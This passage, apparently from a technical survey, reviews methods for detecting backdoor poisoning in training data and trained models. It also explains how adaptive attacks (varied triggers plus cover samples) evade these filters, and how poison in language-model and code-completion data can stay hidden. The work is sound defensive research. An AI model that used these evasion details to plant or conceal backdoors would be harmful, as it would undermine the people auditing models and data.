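This step is called whitening. Suppose the whitened data in the 16-direction example has 64 dimensions. The squared length of a clean sample then averages about 64, with a standard deviation of about 11. The squared length of a poisoned sample averages about 164, whichever of the 16 directions it moved in. Squared length therefore separates the two groups even though no single direction does.

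Squared length has a weakness of its own, because when all the poison lies in one direction, the other 63 dimensions contribute only noise. SPECTRE uses a compromise called the quantum entropy score:

τᵢ = r̃ᵢᵀQr̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

In this formula, Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened samples, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest eigenvalue and I is the identity matrix. When α is 0, the score is the squared length divided by k. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4 throughout. With 250 poisoned images divided between two trigger pixels, scoring by squared length left 69 of them in the data, scoring by the top direction left 97, and the combined score left 30.

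That comparison used one of the weaker settings. In the main experiments, SPECTRE also chose k automatically, by trying many values and keeping the one with the highest average score. The attack success rate after retraining was at most 0.2% in all nine tests with one, two or three trigger pixels. Of 500 poisoned images divided among three trigger pixels, the method removed 153 without whitening, 336 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance and 490 when it used a robust estimate of the covariance.

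SPECTRE still needs an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned, and it has to identify the target class. It chooses the class with the highest average score, which was correct in every test where the backdoor had taken hold. But knowing the target class may not be enough. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) studied poison in training sets that an algorithm had compressed into a few synthetic images. Given the correct class, SPECTRE separated the poison well on a dataset of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, a collection of object photographs.

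### Varied triggers with and without cover samples

Qi and colleagues compared all four methods on CIFAR-10, with 150 poisoned images in every attack. The table gives the share of poisoned images each method removed, averaged over three runs, and the attack success rate after filtering with SPECTRE and retraining.

| Trigger | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE |
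|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Fixed faint picture | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Input-aware | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 7.7% |
| Invisible, sample-specific | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Source-specific | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |

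SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison in the first five attacks, including both with sample-specific triggers, and discarded only 0.2% of the clean images. Spectral signatures removed much less of the poison and discarded more than 4% of the clean images. The older methods had more trouble with a fixed faint picture than with input-aware triggers, so whether the trigger varied does not predict where they failed. These results slightly overstate how well the defences work, because Qi and colleagues trained each network with and without data augmentation and reported whichever result was better for the defence.

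The last two rows are adaptive attacks, which Qi and colleagues designed to break latent separability by poisoning the data alone. In Adaptive-Blend, each altered image carries a different part of one faint picture. In Adaptive-Patch, each carries one of four faint patches. In both attacks, the attacker uses a stronger trigger on the trained model than in the training images. Both also add cover samples chosen at random from all classes, 150 for Adaptive-Blend and 300 for Adaptive-Patch. As in a source-specific backdoor, the cover samples make the representations of poisoned images depend more on the images' own content.

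Qi and colleagues then tested Adaptive-Blend's two components separately to see which one mattered. The fixed faint picture in the table above serves as the version with neither component. The table shows how much poison SPECTRE removed, then the attack success rate after retraining.

| Trigger in the training data | No cover samples | 150 cover samples |
|---|---|---|
| The same picture on every image | 96.4% removed, 5.7% success | 28.0% removed, 32.5% success |
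| A different part on each image | 67.3% removed, 9.1% success | 6.9% removed, 69.0% success |

Variation alone did not defeat SPECTRE, the best clustering method. SPECTRE missed about 49 of the 150 poisoned images, too few to leave a strong backdoor. Cover samples alone hid more of the poison but weakened the attack, which succeeded only 52.1% of the time even without a defence. Combining variation with cover samples defeated SPECTRE. However, the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of variation, because the images in the bottom row also carried a weaker trigger than the one the attacker used later.

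A comparison with patches supports the same conclusion. SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison when Qi and colleagues used the four patches without cover samples, and none when they added cover samples. But when the cover samples came only from particular classes, as in a source-specific backdoor, SPECTRE still removed between 90.0% and 99.3% of the poison despite the four patches. This is probably because the network can then learn a fairly simple rule, in which the trigger works on some classes and not on others. No such rule fits the data when the cover samples are chosen at random.

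### Where the adaptive attacks weaken

Adding cover samples helps an attacker evade detection but makes the attack less successful. SPECTRE removed 45.3% of the Adaptive-Blend poison with 50 cover samples and none with 200 or more. Without any defence, the attack success rate fell from 89.0% with no cover samples to 56.5% with 450.

The number of poisoned samples affects both how often an attack succeeds and how easily it is detected. With only 50 poisoned images, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 18.1% of the time, while Adaptive-Patch succeeded 75.1% of the time. With about 1,000, or 2% of the training set, both attacks became much easier to detect, because the trigger appeared often enough for the network to learn a strong signal for it despite the cover samples.

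Poisoned and clean representations also remained partly separated at 150 images. Silhouette scores were low, at 0.11 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.09 for Adaptive-Patch, compared with at least 0.26 for the other attacks. However, the two groups still differed when Qi and colleagues fitted the best linear boundary between them. They knew which samples were poisoned, which a defender does not, but the result suggests that a better filter may be possible.

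Results on other networks and datasets are less consistent. On VGG-16, a larger network, spectral signatures removed 59.3% of the Adaptive-Blend poison and 53.3% of the Adaptive-Patch poison, while SPECTRE removed none of either. On traffic signs, SPECTRE removed all the fixed-patch poison but none of the input-aware, source-specific or fixed blended poison. Qi and colleagues had SPECTRE delete samples only from the class with the highest score, so it may have chosen the wrong class. On the same dataset, spectral signatures removed 96.2% of the input-aware poison but also 17.8% of the clean images.

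A defender should therefore be wary of choosing a filter based on CIFAR-10 results, which make up most published results. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences they reviewed were tested on CIFAR-10 or the MNIST digits. A defender can test a filter by planting a known backdoor, preferably with varied triggers and cover samples, in a copy of their own dataset and seeing whether the filter finds it.

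### Newer defences

Several defences from 2025 and 2026 respond to the adaptive attacks, though not all were tested against the combination that defeated SPECTRE. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) checks labels using CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions. If an image's label fits the suspect network's prediction but not CLIP's, the image is likely to be poisoned. In the test, each poisoned image contained a random half of the trigger, at a strength that varied between images. The method missed many poisoned images, but most of those had a weak trigger, and it caught most of the images with a strong one. The poison was easier to find in this test because there were no cover samples and the poison rate was 5%, compared with 0.3% for the 150 images in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

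Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, identify the poisoned classes, then extract the most important part of the trigger and use it to find individual poisoned images. They compare the method with SCAn and two other defences. Extracting the trigger this way requires the poisoned images to share some part of it, so the method suits a blended trigger better than one that changes completely from image to image.

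*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) makes a stronger claim against Adaptive-Blend itself, reporting very good results on CIFAR-10. Its method separates the features that ordinary members of a class share from those that come from a backdoor. The detector also remained highly effective against an attack designed to violate the method's own assumption, with triggers that contain material from the target class.

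Changing how a method measures similarity may not be enough to catch adaptive attacks. According to *TED-LaST* (2025), both adaptive attacks also evade TED, an earlier detector that compares samples by their neighbours instead of by distance. *TED-LaST* proposes a more robust version and tests it on harder attacks, in which the target label varies as well as the trigger. Such attacks could spread the poison over several classes, leaving less in each for a class-by-class filter to find. However, the attacker must control the training process to carry them out.

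That requirement can work in the defender's favour. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) trains a network with separate branches, so that one learns the backdoor and another learns the ordinary task. The researchers tested this defence on poisoned images optimised to have nearly the same representations as clean ones. Without the defence, the attack succeeded 80.84% of the time on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy was only 75.58%, low enough to arouse suspicion. With the defence, attack success fell to 1.90% and clean accuracy rose to 90.03%. According to the paper, the disguise depends on a special term in the attacker's training objective and carries over poorly when the defender trains a network without that term.

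## Screening training data by how samples are learned and what they influence

Clustering methods examine a network after training it on the suspect data, so they work only if the poisoned samples separate from the clean ones in the trained network. A defender can also study the training itself, either by measuring how quickly the network learns each sample or by changing the training so that clean and poisoned samples behave differently. A third approach estimates how each sample affects the network's predictions on other samples. None of these methods requires the triggers to look alike, but each relies on an assumption about learning that may not hold when the trigger varies.

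### Samples that the network learns quickly

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images while training on CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, each at a 10% poison rate. For all nine attacks, the loss on poisoned images fell faster during the first few epochs. For six of them, including one with input-aware triggers, it was almost zero after two epochs. A trigger is a simpler clue to the label than the ordinary content of an image. The researchers argue that an attacker can't easily avoid this fast learning, because a trigger that is hard to learn makes the attack weaker or requires more poisoned samples.

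Deleting the samples with the lowest loss is not enough. Some poisoned images keep a high loss early on, and the input-aware attack can succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned images. Later in training, many clean images have a low loss too. Anti-backdoor learning therefore widens the gap first and then makes use of the poison it finds:

1. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, train with the loss sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where ℓ is a sample's ordinary loss and γ is a threshold, set to 0.5. If ℓ falls below 0.5, the sign turns negative and training pushes the loss back up. This holds clean samples near the threshold, while the loss on poisoned samples falls so fast that it drops through.
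2. Set aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.
3. For the remaining 80 epochs, minimise the loss on the other 99% of the data and maximise it on the isolated 1%.

The last step makes the network unlearn the link between the trigger and the target label, even though most of the poisoned samples are still in the data. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 3.0% for a fixed patch and to 18.5% for input-aware triggers, and clean accuracy rose slightly in both cases. On traffic signs, the success rate for input-aware triggers fell to 6.2%. Faint triggers that blend into the background were harder to isolate because clean images can contain similar patterns, and an attack that blended a picture into the traffic signs still succeeded 24.6% of the time.

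Anti-backdoor learning did much worse in later tests. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) chose the lowest poison rate at which each attack still worked well. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the success of a fixed patch to 7.7%, but input-aware triggers still worked 95.8% of the time and invisible sample-specific ones 99.6%. Part of the problem may be the size of the isolated group. At a 10% poison rate, all 500 isolated images can be poisoned. If the attacker uses only 150 poisoned images, at least 350 of the 500 are clean, and much of the unlearning is applied to clean images.

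Learning speed can also fail to reveal poison when there is a lot of it. In *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023) kept the poison rate at 10% and used anti-backdoor learning to flag about a tenth of CIFAR-10. This caught 89.7% of the images poisoned with a fixed patch, 18.9% of the warped images and 0.2% of those with input-aware triggers. Flagging a tenth at random would have caught about 10% of the poison, so the network must have learned the input-aware images more slowly than many clean ones.

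These results conflict with the rapid drop in loss that Li and colleagues saw for input-aware triggers at the same poison rate. The two groups trained different networks and may also have reproduced the attack differently. Detection also depends on the dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the method caught 94.4% of the warped images and 72.5% of the input-aware ones. Clean accuracy was below 60%, so the loss on clean images probably fell slowly enough for poisoned images to stand out even with a difficult trigger.

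Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, observed the same difference in timing inside the network. Images with a fixed patch or a blended picture formed their own cluster early in training. Warped images began to separate from clean ones only in the later phases, when many clean samples also have a low loss.

### Making clean samples hard to fit

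Instead of waiting for a difference to appear, a defender can create one. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker who only supplies data has no further control after handing it over, while the defender can train on it in any way. A network used only to find poison doesn't have to be accurate. Their method, confusion training, deliberately ruins its ability to recognise ordinary images:

1. Train a network normally on the suspect data.
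2. Continue training on two batches at a time. One contains suspect samples with their existing labels. The other, called the confusion batch, contains clean reference images with random wrong labels.
3. At each step, minimise [ℓ(suspect) + (λ − 1) · ℓ(confusion)] / λ, with λ large enough for the confusion batch to dominate.
4. Flag every suspect sample whose label the network still predicts.

Suppose the target label is "cat". Repeated training on the confusion batches, which label pictures of cats as ships, frogs or trucks, stops the network from predicting "cat" for an ordinary cat. But no image in these batches carries the trigger, so the network keeps the link between the trigger and "cat". It still predicts the poisoned label, "cat", for a poisoned picture of an aeroplane.

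The defender draws new wrong labels at every step, because a network could memorise fixed ones and would then fit the clean suspect samples as well. After each round of training, the method discards some of the samples with the highest loss, which are mostly clean, and repeats the process on the rest, so the proportion of poisoned samples rises each round. The final check covers only the classes that a separate test identifies as likely targets.

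The method relies on the assumption that a network can learn the trigger without the normal features. It also detected source-specific backdoors, for which this assumption seems doubtful because they depend on the image's class as well as the trigger. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with the default 2,000 clean reference images and with only 250.

| Trigger | Poison found, 2,000 references | Clean images flagged | Poison found, 250 references | Clean images flagged |
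|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | 99.8% | 1.4% | 96.2% | 15.8% |
| Invisible, sample-specific | 100% | 0.7% | 99.8% | 5.4% |
| Image warping | 96.5% | 0.3% | 95.6% | 10.8% |
| Source-specific | 100% | 1.5% | 100% | 16.8% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 96.0% | 2.8% | 84.3% | 17.2% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 96.2% | 3.5% | 92.7% | 21.4% |

With 2,000 reference images, the attack success rate after filtering and retraining was below 4% in all six cases. A smaller reference set represents ordinary images less well, so the network continues to fit many clean samples and the filter discards them. Losing these samples was tolerable on CIFAR-10, where retrained networks still had a clean accuracy above 91%. A defender without a trusted set could try to extract one from the suspect data using Meta-Sift, a method designed for this purpose.

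In the same tests, SPECTRE did better than in the group's earlier experiments, where the clustering method had missed almost all the adaptive poison. It found 90.2% of the Adaptive-Blend poison and 77.8% of the Adaptive-Patch poison. The choice of network is a likely reason, because Qi and colleagues show that Adaptive-Blend poison separates much more clearly in a standard network of 11.2 million parameters than in a reduced one of 270,000. On traffic signs, SPECTRE found neither type of poison, while confusion training found 98.3% and 94.2%, respectively.

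Confusion training was stable on ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed on VGG16 and DenseNet121, which are harder to train. A defender can still use one of those harder architectures for the final model, since a different network can clean the data first.

Confusion training is more vulnerable to triggers that resemble the target class. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested it against a clean-label attack whose trigger is closely tied to that class's normal features. When confusion training destroys those features, it also damages the trigger, and the poisoned samples no longer stand out. Pan and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on tuning and varied with the poison rate, whereas Qi and colleagues had reported consistent detection at rates from 0.1% to 10% for most attacks. Because these findings differ, a defender should test the method at several poison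 rates before relying on it.

### Opposing objectives

ASSET, short for Active Separation via Offset, uses clean reference data in a different way. It trains a detector network to do one thing on the reference data and the opposite on the suspect data. In the version for unlabelled data, both objectives concern the spread of the detector's scores for the k classes:

L = (1/k) Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)²

Here fᵢ is the score for class i and f̄ is the average score. The detector alternates between lowering L on a batch of reference images and raising it on a batch of suspect images. Clean suspect images resemble the reference images, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Only the raising step applies to poisoned images, so their scores spread further apart.

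This simple version fails in two situations. If poisoned samples are rare, a batch of suspect images contains few or none, so training raises the detector's values almost entirely for clean images. If the network learns the trigger slowly, training must continue for so long that the detector memorises individual images. It can then give low values to the reference images and high values to all the suspect ones, clean or poisoned.

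ASSET therefore adds an inner loop that selects which suspect images to use in the upward step. A small network with 128 hidden neurons uses the outputs of a backdoored model to classify images as reference or suspect. It can't confidently separate clean suspect images from reference images, because both come from the same distribution. The images it most confidently classifies as suspect are therefore likely to be poisoned, and only those are used in the upward step. The method needs neither a list of triggers nor labels for the reference data, but the poisoned images must differ recognisably from the reference images.

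The defender has to choose a cut-off without knowing the poison rate. ASSET assumes that at most half of the data is poisoned, ignores the half with the highest values and fits a normal distribution to the rest. It then removes samples that are extremely unlikely under that distribution.

Pan and colleagues used 1,000 unlabelled reference images and compared ASSET with seven other methods in 56 attack settings. Only ASSET detected the clean-label attack described above. It also worked in self-supervised learning, where the suspect data has no labels, and in transfer learning, where the defender fine-tunes an existing model. Clustering performs worse in transfer learning because a fine-tuned network's representations separate poisoned from clean samples less clearly than those of a network trained from scratch.

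Yuan and colleagues obtained much worse results with ASSET, but they used a different network and gave every method only ten clean images per class, or 100 for CIFAR-10. On that dataset, ASSET found 3.2% of the fixed-patch poison and 2.8% of the input-aware poison. It found 97.2% of the Adaptive-Blend poison but also flagged 39.5% of the clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, where the same rule provided 2,000 reference images, ASSET found 95.1% of the fixed-patch poison. It still found only 3.1% of the input-aware poison and none of the warped images, so the small reference set doesn't explain every failure.

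### Gradient directions within a class

Yuan and colleagues observed that a network's representations of a poisoned aeroplane image and a clean cat image start far apart but end up similar, leading to the same prediction. They reasoned that the two images should approach that prediction from different directions. Their own detector, AGPD, measures the direction with an activation gradient, which shows how the score for the sample's label would change if each activation at a given layer increased slightly.

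For each class, the defender chooses one clean reference image and measures the angle between its gradient and that of every training sample with the same label. The sample at the largest angle then serves as a second point of comparison, and the defender measures all the angles again from there. The spread of the class is

ρ = √(average of (cos θ_ref − cos θ_far)²)

where θ_ref is a sample's angle from the reference and θ_far is its angle from the farthest sample. If all the gradients point the same way, ρ is 0. If they split into two opposite directions, it is 2. A class with an unusually high ρ compared with the others is probably the target, and the defender uses the layer where the difference is clearest.

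Within that class, the method gives each sample a closeness score:

s = (1 − cos θ_far) / [(1 − cos θ_far) + (1 − cos θ_ref)]

AGPD removes samples with s below 0.05, meaning their gap from the farthest sample is less than a nineteenth of their gap from the reference. It then finds a new farthest sample and repeats the process. It thus assumes that the poisoned samples removed in one round have similar gradients, whatever their triggers look like. Because each round uses a new farthest sample, AGPD could in principle remove several different groups in turn.

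The table compares the share of poisoned samples that three methods found in tests by Yuan and colleagues at a 10% poisoning rate. Yuan and colleagues also designed AGPD, so the comparison may favour it.

| Trigger | Anti-backdoor learning, CIFAR-10 | Anti-backdoor learning, Tiny ImageNet | ASSET, CIFAR-10 | ASSET, Tiny ImageNet | AGPD, CIFAR-10 | AGPD, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
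| Fixed patch | 89.7% | 95.5% | 3.2% | 95.1% | 90.1% | 99.9% |
| Invisible, sample-specific | 67.4% | 95.2% | 3.6% | 26.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Image warping | 18.9% | 94.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| Input-aware | 0.2% | 72.5% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 88.3% | 99.9% |
| Source-specific | 33.8% | 32.3% | 7.7% | 35.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.1% | 9.0% | 97.2% | 72.0% | 89.3% | 100% |

AGPD flagged at most 1.1% of the clean images in these tests. However, a poison rate of 10% also makes clustering easier, and SCAn found 99.2% of both the input-aware and the Adaptive-Blend poison on CIFAR-10, more than AGPD did. The advantage of gradients was clearer at a poison rate of 0.5%, where SCAn found almost nothing and AGPD still found around 90% for most attacks. AGPD also needs little clean data. With one reference image per class, it found more than 90% of the poison for many attacks. Its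 main drawback is computation, because the defender has to examine every layer to find the best one.

### Influence and the strongest feature

All these methods treat poisoned samples as foreign to the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) dispute this with an example in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats without changing the labels. A network trained on these pictures became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. The hat works as a trigger, yet each altered picture is a correctly labelled cat wearing a hat, which could occur in a clean dataset.

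An attacker may not need to alter the training data. A network trained on ordinary ImageNet can classify another object as a tennis ball if someone adds a small tennis ball to the picture. Deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. It is unclear why a filter meant to remove hats should keep tennis balls and antlers. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that the task has no definite answer unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack.

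Pan and colleagues argue that if poisoned samples never occur in the clean distribution, the two distributions do not overlap, and a standard result in statistics guarantees that a perfect detector exists. The hat example does not meet this condition. Even where the condition holds, the result gives no procedure for finding the detector.

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues choose one that is tied to the attack's success: the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they consider networks trained on random subsets of the data. Let g(k) be the average output on samples with a given feature when the subset contains exactly k other samples with that feature. The output here is the margin, a measure of how strongly the network favours the sample's label. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such sample:

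s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A network trained without poisoned samples should not give triggered images the target label, so g starts low. If the attack works, g is high when all the poisoned samples are present, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. The researchers argue that if another feature with as many samples were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the attacker's trigger first.

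The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the algorithm estimates influence between individual samples. It uses datamodels, which approximate a network's output on a sample z as a sum of weights, one for each sample in the subset used to train the network. A large positive weight means including that training sample makes the network more confident about z. To estimate the weights for CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the dataset.

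The weights form a matrix W with a row and a column for every training sample. Poisoned samples help the network learn one another's labels, so they should form a block of high values. If v is a list of zeros and ones that marks a group of p samples out of n, the algorithm looks for the group that maximises

vᵀ(W − diag((p/n) 1ᵀW))v

The subtracted term is the support that a random group of the same size would give each sample. Finding the best group exactly is too slow, so the algorithm starts with a random group and swaps samples in and out until the total stops improving. It does this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. Samples that appear in many of the final groups receive high scores, and the defender usually removes the top 10%.

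After filtering by influence and retraining, accuracy on triggered images was above 83% in all eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 tested, which had poison rates from 1.5% to 10%. In one version, the backdoor had reduced accuracy on triggered images to 19.9%. Filtering and retraining raised it to 85.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. On the same data, the SPECTRE defense left accuracy on triggered images at 20.2%.

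The assumption failed at first in a dataset with a 5% poison rate. A random half of that dataset contains about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the network to learn the backdoor completely. Adding one more changed nothing, so the measured strength was close to zero. The strength estimate ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one only 60.9% of the time (chance is 50%). Training on random 30% subsets instead, with about 750 poisoned images each, raised the figure to 99.3%. The researchers could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A real defender would have to use a lot of compute to try several subset sizes, without being able to check which one worked.

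Sample-specific triggers could in principle count as a single feature, because the definition covers any property that an image either has or lacks, including having passed through a particular generator. If learning one generated trigger helps the network recognise the next, the poisoned samples will support one another in the matrix. But the attacks in the study used fixed patterns, so it doesn't show whether this support remains strong when each trigger differs.

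### Tracing a bad output to its source

Influence is easier to investigate when the defender has already seen the backdoor triggered. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that fine-tunes a model to complete programmers' code. A user reports an unsafe completion, and the company wants to find the training files that caused it. The company has the training data, the user's prompt and the completion, but no record of the gradients from training.

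CodeTracer works in three stages. First, the language model GPT-4.1 writes a structured description, or fingerprint, of the unsafe behaviour, including other ways to write the same code. A smaller model then splits the training files into functions and compares each function with the unsafe snippet, keeping the 500 files with the closest matches. Finally, GPT-4.1 checks each of these files against the fingerprint for the same unsafe logic.

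This approach assumes that poisoned files contain recognisably similar unsafe code, but their triggers can vary. The tests covered eight attacks with three kinds of vulnerability, such as displaying web pages through an unsafe template function. CodeTracer missed between 0% and 3% of the poisoned files. After the flagged files were removed, the attack success rate was at most 3%. The lowest miss rate among the ten rival methods was 17%, though several of them were designed to attribute an answer to parts of the model's input rather than to its training data.

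The collected dataset contained 1,080,606 Python files, but each standard search covered 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones (140 for one attack). In a separate test with 8 million clean files, the system still traced the poison accurately. A search took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a false-positive rate that rounds to 0.00. Only 20 files were poisoned, however, so about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean. Deleting 40 extra files does little harm, but a company that wanted to identify the attacker would need to check each one. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that the three unsafe patterns are common in ordinary code, so false positives depend on how much similar code the clean files contain. It also notes that GPT-4.1 both writes the fingerprint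 and judges the candidates, and that some of the rival methods came from the same research group.

When attackers who knew the system padded the malicious functions with irrelevant code and added comments to mislead GPT-4.1, the miss rate stayed at a few per cent. Someone could also report an invented unsafe completion to make the company remove legitimate files, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person should review reports first. The method also can't act until someone notices a bad output.

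### When clean data strengthens the poison

CodeTracer relies on poisoned files containing the bad behaviour, but some poisoned samples don't contain it. The number lists in *Homeopathic Learning* contained no German, so a search for German text would have found nothing. Training on the poisoned lists alone would not have exposed them either, because the student model learned the backdoor only after the researchers mixed in ordinary lists. Adding 100,000 ordinary lists to 5,000 poisoned ones raised the share of German answers to prompts containing the trigger name, Michael, from 0% to 72.0%.

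The effect also occurs in a simple image classifier with no teacher model. The researchers put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The training data also included unpatched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with correct labels. The network classified only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched digits from 0 to 4, the rate rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate from 9.8% to 6.2%, so the increase did not come from the amount of data alone.

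The explanation is that the poisoned samples leave the network with two possible causes for the behaviour. Every poisoned list contains both the task, which is continuing a sequence of numbers, and the trigger, which is the name Michael. The network tends to associate German with the task, and the association then has no effect in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The researchers describe this with a regression model in which the share of the behaviour that passes to the student is

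L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c)]

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constant a represents the resistance to associating the behaviour with the task, and c represents the resistance to associating it with the trigger. The researchers use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned samples and no clean ones, L is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 closely matched clean samples, the last term falls from 30 to 0.015 and L rises to about 76%. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at about 3%.

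The experiments followed this pattern. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data produced no German, and mixing the two reduced the effect without removing it. But the explanation does not cover every result, because a second language model learned the behaviour from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

Testing one supplier's data separately is risky. A company could train a model on the new batch, find nothing wrong, and then unknowingly create the backdoor by mixing the batch with similar data of its own. Influence estimates from the batch alone have the same weakness, so the defender should estimate influence on the mixture that will train the final model.

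Removing the names from the prompts eliminated the effect in all nine settings the researchers tried. They suggest removing or standardising features that identify a data source before combining datasets, but have not tested this as a defence. It would be harder to apply to a varied trigger, because there is no single name or tag to remove. All the poisoned samples in each experiment carried the same trigger, so it is also unknown whether clean data strengthens a sample-specific backdoor in the same way.

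## Testing a trained classifier by reconstructing its trigger

Someone who downloads a trained model usually can't screen its training data, but they can examine the model itself. With access to its parameters, they can calculate how each small change to an image would alter the output, then search for a change that makes the model give one particular label to a whole set of clean images. This search is called trigger reconstruction, and it needs a constraint that distinguishes a backdoor from the ordinary weaknesses of neural networks. Originally, the constraint was that a single small trigger must work on every image. Later methods allow the pixel changes to vary between images and impose a similar constraint elsewhere in the network.

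### The smallest trigger for each class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a clean classifier label pictures of many different things as "cat" requires changing a large part of each picture. If "cat" is the target label of a backdoor, adding the attacker's trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works on all the pictures can't be larger than the trigger.

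Neural Cleanse looks for that change with the patch formula used for BadNets, x' = x(1 − m) + p m. The mask m can take any value between 0 and 1, so the search can adjust it gradually. For each class t, the algorithm looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(f(x'), t) + λ|m|

over the clean images. The first term is the loss for classifying the altered images as t. The second is the size of the mask, which is the sum of its entries, multiplied by a weight λ. The algorithm adjusts λ as it runs so that more than 99% of the altered images still receive the label t. Every image gets the same m and p.

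The result is one mask size for each class, and the defender checks whether any of them is abnormally small:

1. Find the median mask size.
2. Calculate how far each size is from the median, ignoring the sign, and take the median of these distances. This is the median absolute deviation.
3. Divide each class's distance by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation to get its anomaly index.
4. Flag any class with a mask smaller than the median and an index above 2.

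The constant 1.4826 makes the median absolute deviation comparable to a standard deviation when the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. Medians suit this task because one tiny mask hardly affects them.

Suppose the ten classes of a model need masks of size 20, 88, 92, 95, 98, 102, 105, 108, 112 and 115. The median is 100. The distances from it are 80, 12, 8, 5, 2, 2, 5, 8, 12 and 15, and their median (the median absolute deviation) is 8. The anomaly index of the first class is 80 / (1.4826 × 8) = 6.7, well above the cut-off. Now suppose the trigger differs from image to image, so that no small mask works on all of them and the first class needs a mask of size 85. The median and the median absolute deviation stay the same, but the index falls to 15 / (1.4826 × 8) = 1.3, and the defender misses the backdoor.

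Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models. In four, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two came from an earlier attack that designs its trigger to excite chosen neurons. All six had an index above 3, and the matching clean models all stayed below 2. In two of the backdoored models, the method also flagged classes that the attacker had not targeted, including 23 of the 1,283 people in a face recogniser.

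The reconstructed trigger may not look much like the real one, because the search looks for the smallest change that makes the model predict a given class, and that need not be the attacker's trigger. For the white squares, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the right place but was smaller. For the other two models, it appeared somewhere else and was much smaller, with a mask size of 311 instead of 3,481 in one case.

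### Which variation the search tolerates

Neural Cleanse can detect some backdoors whose trigger varies. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested it on a traffic-sign classifier with nine triggers for the same target label, each a white square in a different position. A single run found only one trigger, which was enough to identify the model as backdoored. To find the others, the defender has to disable the first trigger and search again.

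The method can also be adapted to source-specific backdoors, which it mostly missed in the tests by Tang and colleagues. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest searching each pair of source and target classes separately, using only images from the source class. This worked in a test with one backdoored pair of handwritten digits. Ten classes require 90 searches instead of ten, which is manageable. The face recogniser has about 1.6 million pairs, and checking them all would take about nine months on one graphics processor at the 14.6 seconds per search measured for single classes. Wang, Yao and colleagues propose a divide-and-conquer search to shorten this but did not test it.

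Large uniform triggers can also defeat the method. On 32 by 32 traffic-sign images, it stopped working once the white square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, because the reconstructed mask was then about as big as those of the other classes. The limit depends on how much of an image must change for the classifier to assign it to an ordinary class, and was 18% of the image for handwritten digits but 39% for the face recogniser.

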